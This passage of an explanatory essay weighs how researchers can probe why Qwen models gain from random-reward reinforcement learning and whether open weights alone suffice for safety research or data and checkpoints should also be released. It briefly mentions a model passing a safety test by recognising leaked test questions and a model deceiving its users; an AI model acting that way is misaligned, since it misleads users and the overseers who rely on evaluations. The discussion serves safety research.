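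Training a model further can show that a suspected cause is possible. Wu, Zhang and colleagues cite work in which extra training on high-quality maths text made Llama much better at maths, both before and after reinforcement learning. The result makes it plausible that maths text accounts for much of the difference between Llama and Qwen, but it can't show how Alibaba trained Qwen.

Repeating a finding in another model family is stronger evidence when the two families have little in common. Shao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually responded alike to bad rewards, so testing a second Qwen model adds little. Families from different developers also overlap, because developers train on many of the same web pages and some train on the outputs of each other's models. A failure to repeat a finding is harder to interpret. Random rewards didn't help Llama on MATH-500, which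 fits equally well whether Qwen improved because of leaked test questions, its habit of writing code or its greater skill at maths.

Olmo 3 allows the most direct tests. Its developers also offer RL-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model. Ettinger and colleagues recommend it for experiments because it reaches a reasonable score with much less compute than DAPO, a common benchmark for this kind of training. A researcher could add MATH-500 questions to the training data of a late checkpoint, train the model with random rewards, and compare its gain with that of an otherwise identical model not trained on the questions. A clear difference would show that a leak can cause gains like Qwen's. Without a clear difference, a leak might still have mattered in Qwen, which may have been trained on the questions many more times.

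### Whether weights are enough for safety research

For many safety questions, the final weights are enough. To decide whether to use a model, people mostly need to know what it does now, how easily someone can make it misbehave, and whether a fix works. None of this depends on where the behaviour came from. Researchers can also test what further training would bring out by training the model further. Mao and colleagues gave the same training with correct rewards to two OLMo checkpoints that had both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. In their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Anyone with only those two sets of weights could have found the difference. Few groups could afford to retrain a large model, even if they had all its data.

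The case for releasing more is strongest when the aim is to prevent a problem in the next model. If a model deceives its users, its developer needs to know which data or training stage to change, and outsiders need the same information to check the developer's explanation. Leaked test questions are also a safety problem, because a model that has read a safety test may pass it by recognising it. Lambert, who helped to build OLMo, argues more generally that AI needs more openness for safety and long-term innovation. In the arguments over Qwen's maths scores, for example, researchers have spent more than a year on indirect tests, while someone with the training data could have searched it for the questions and counted the copies.

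Developers have legal reasons to keep training data private. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that four whole books, two of them under copyright in the United States, were extracted almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It adds that regulators could decide either way on whether a model counts as a copy of text it has memorised. A company that published its data while lawsuits continue would be distributing the works themselves and giving possible claimants a list of them. These reasons apply much less to checkpoints, which contain no readable list and raise much the same legal question as the final weights.

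Developers have commercial reasons to withhold both data and checkpoints. Barbero and colleagues describe data for later training as a significant competitive asset, and checkpoints would help rivals work out a training schedule. Competitors can already extract useful substitutes from the weights, which weakens this argument somewhat. But a developer could respond by no longer releasing weights, and Morris and colleagues advise caution about such releases.

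Misuse is another reason to withhold data and checkpoints. Training data can include personal information, dangerous technical material and large sets of harmful requests written for safety training. A checkpoint from before safety training may answer requests that the finished model refuses. For families like Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, the checkpoint risk already exists because the developers have published base versions. It is a stronger reason to withhold checkpoints when a developer has released only an instruct model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

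A developer that doesn't release everything could still publish checkpoints without the data, let vetted researchers search the data, or answer specific questions about it. For example, Alibaba could disclose how many copies of each MATH-500 question were in Qwen2.5's training data without releasing any text. Outsiders would have to take much of this on trust, but they could catch some false answers by testing whether the model reproduces text that the developer says was not in the data.
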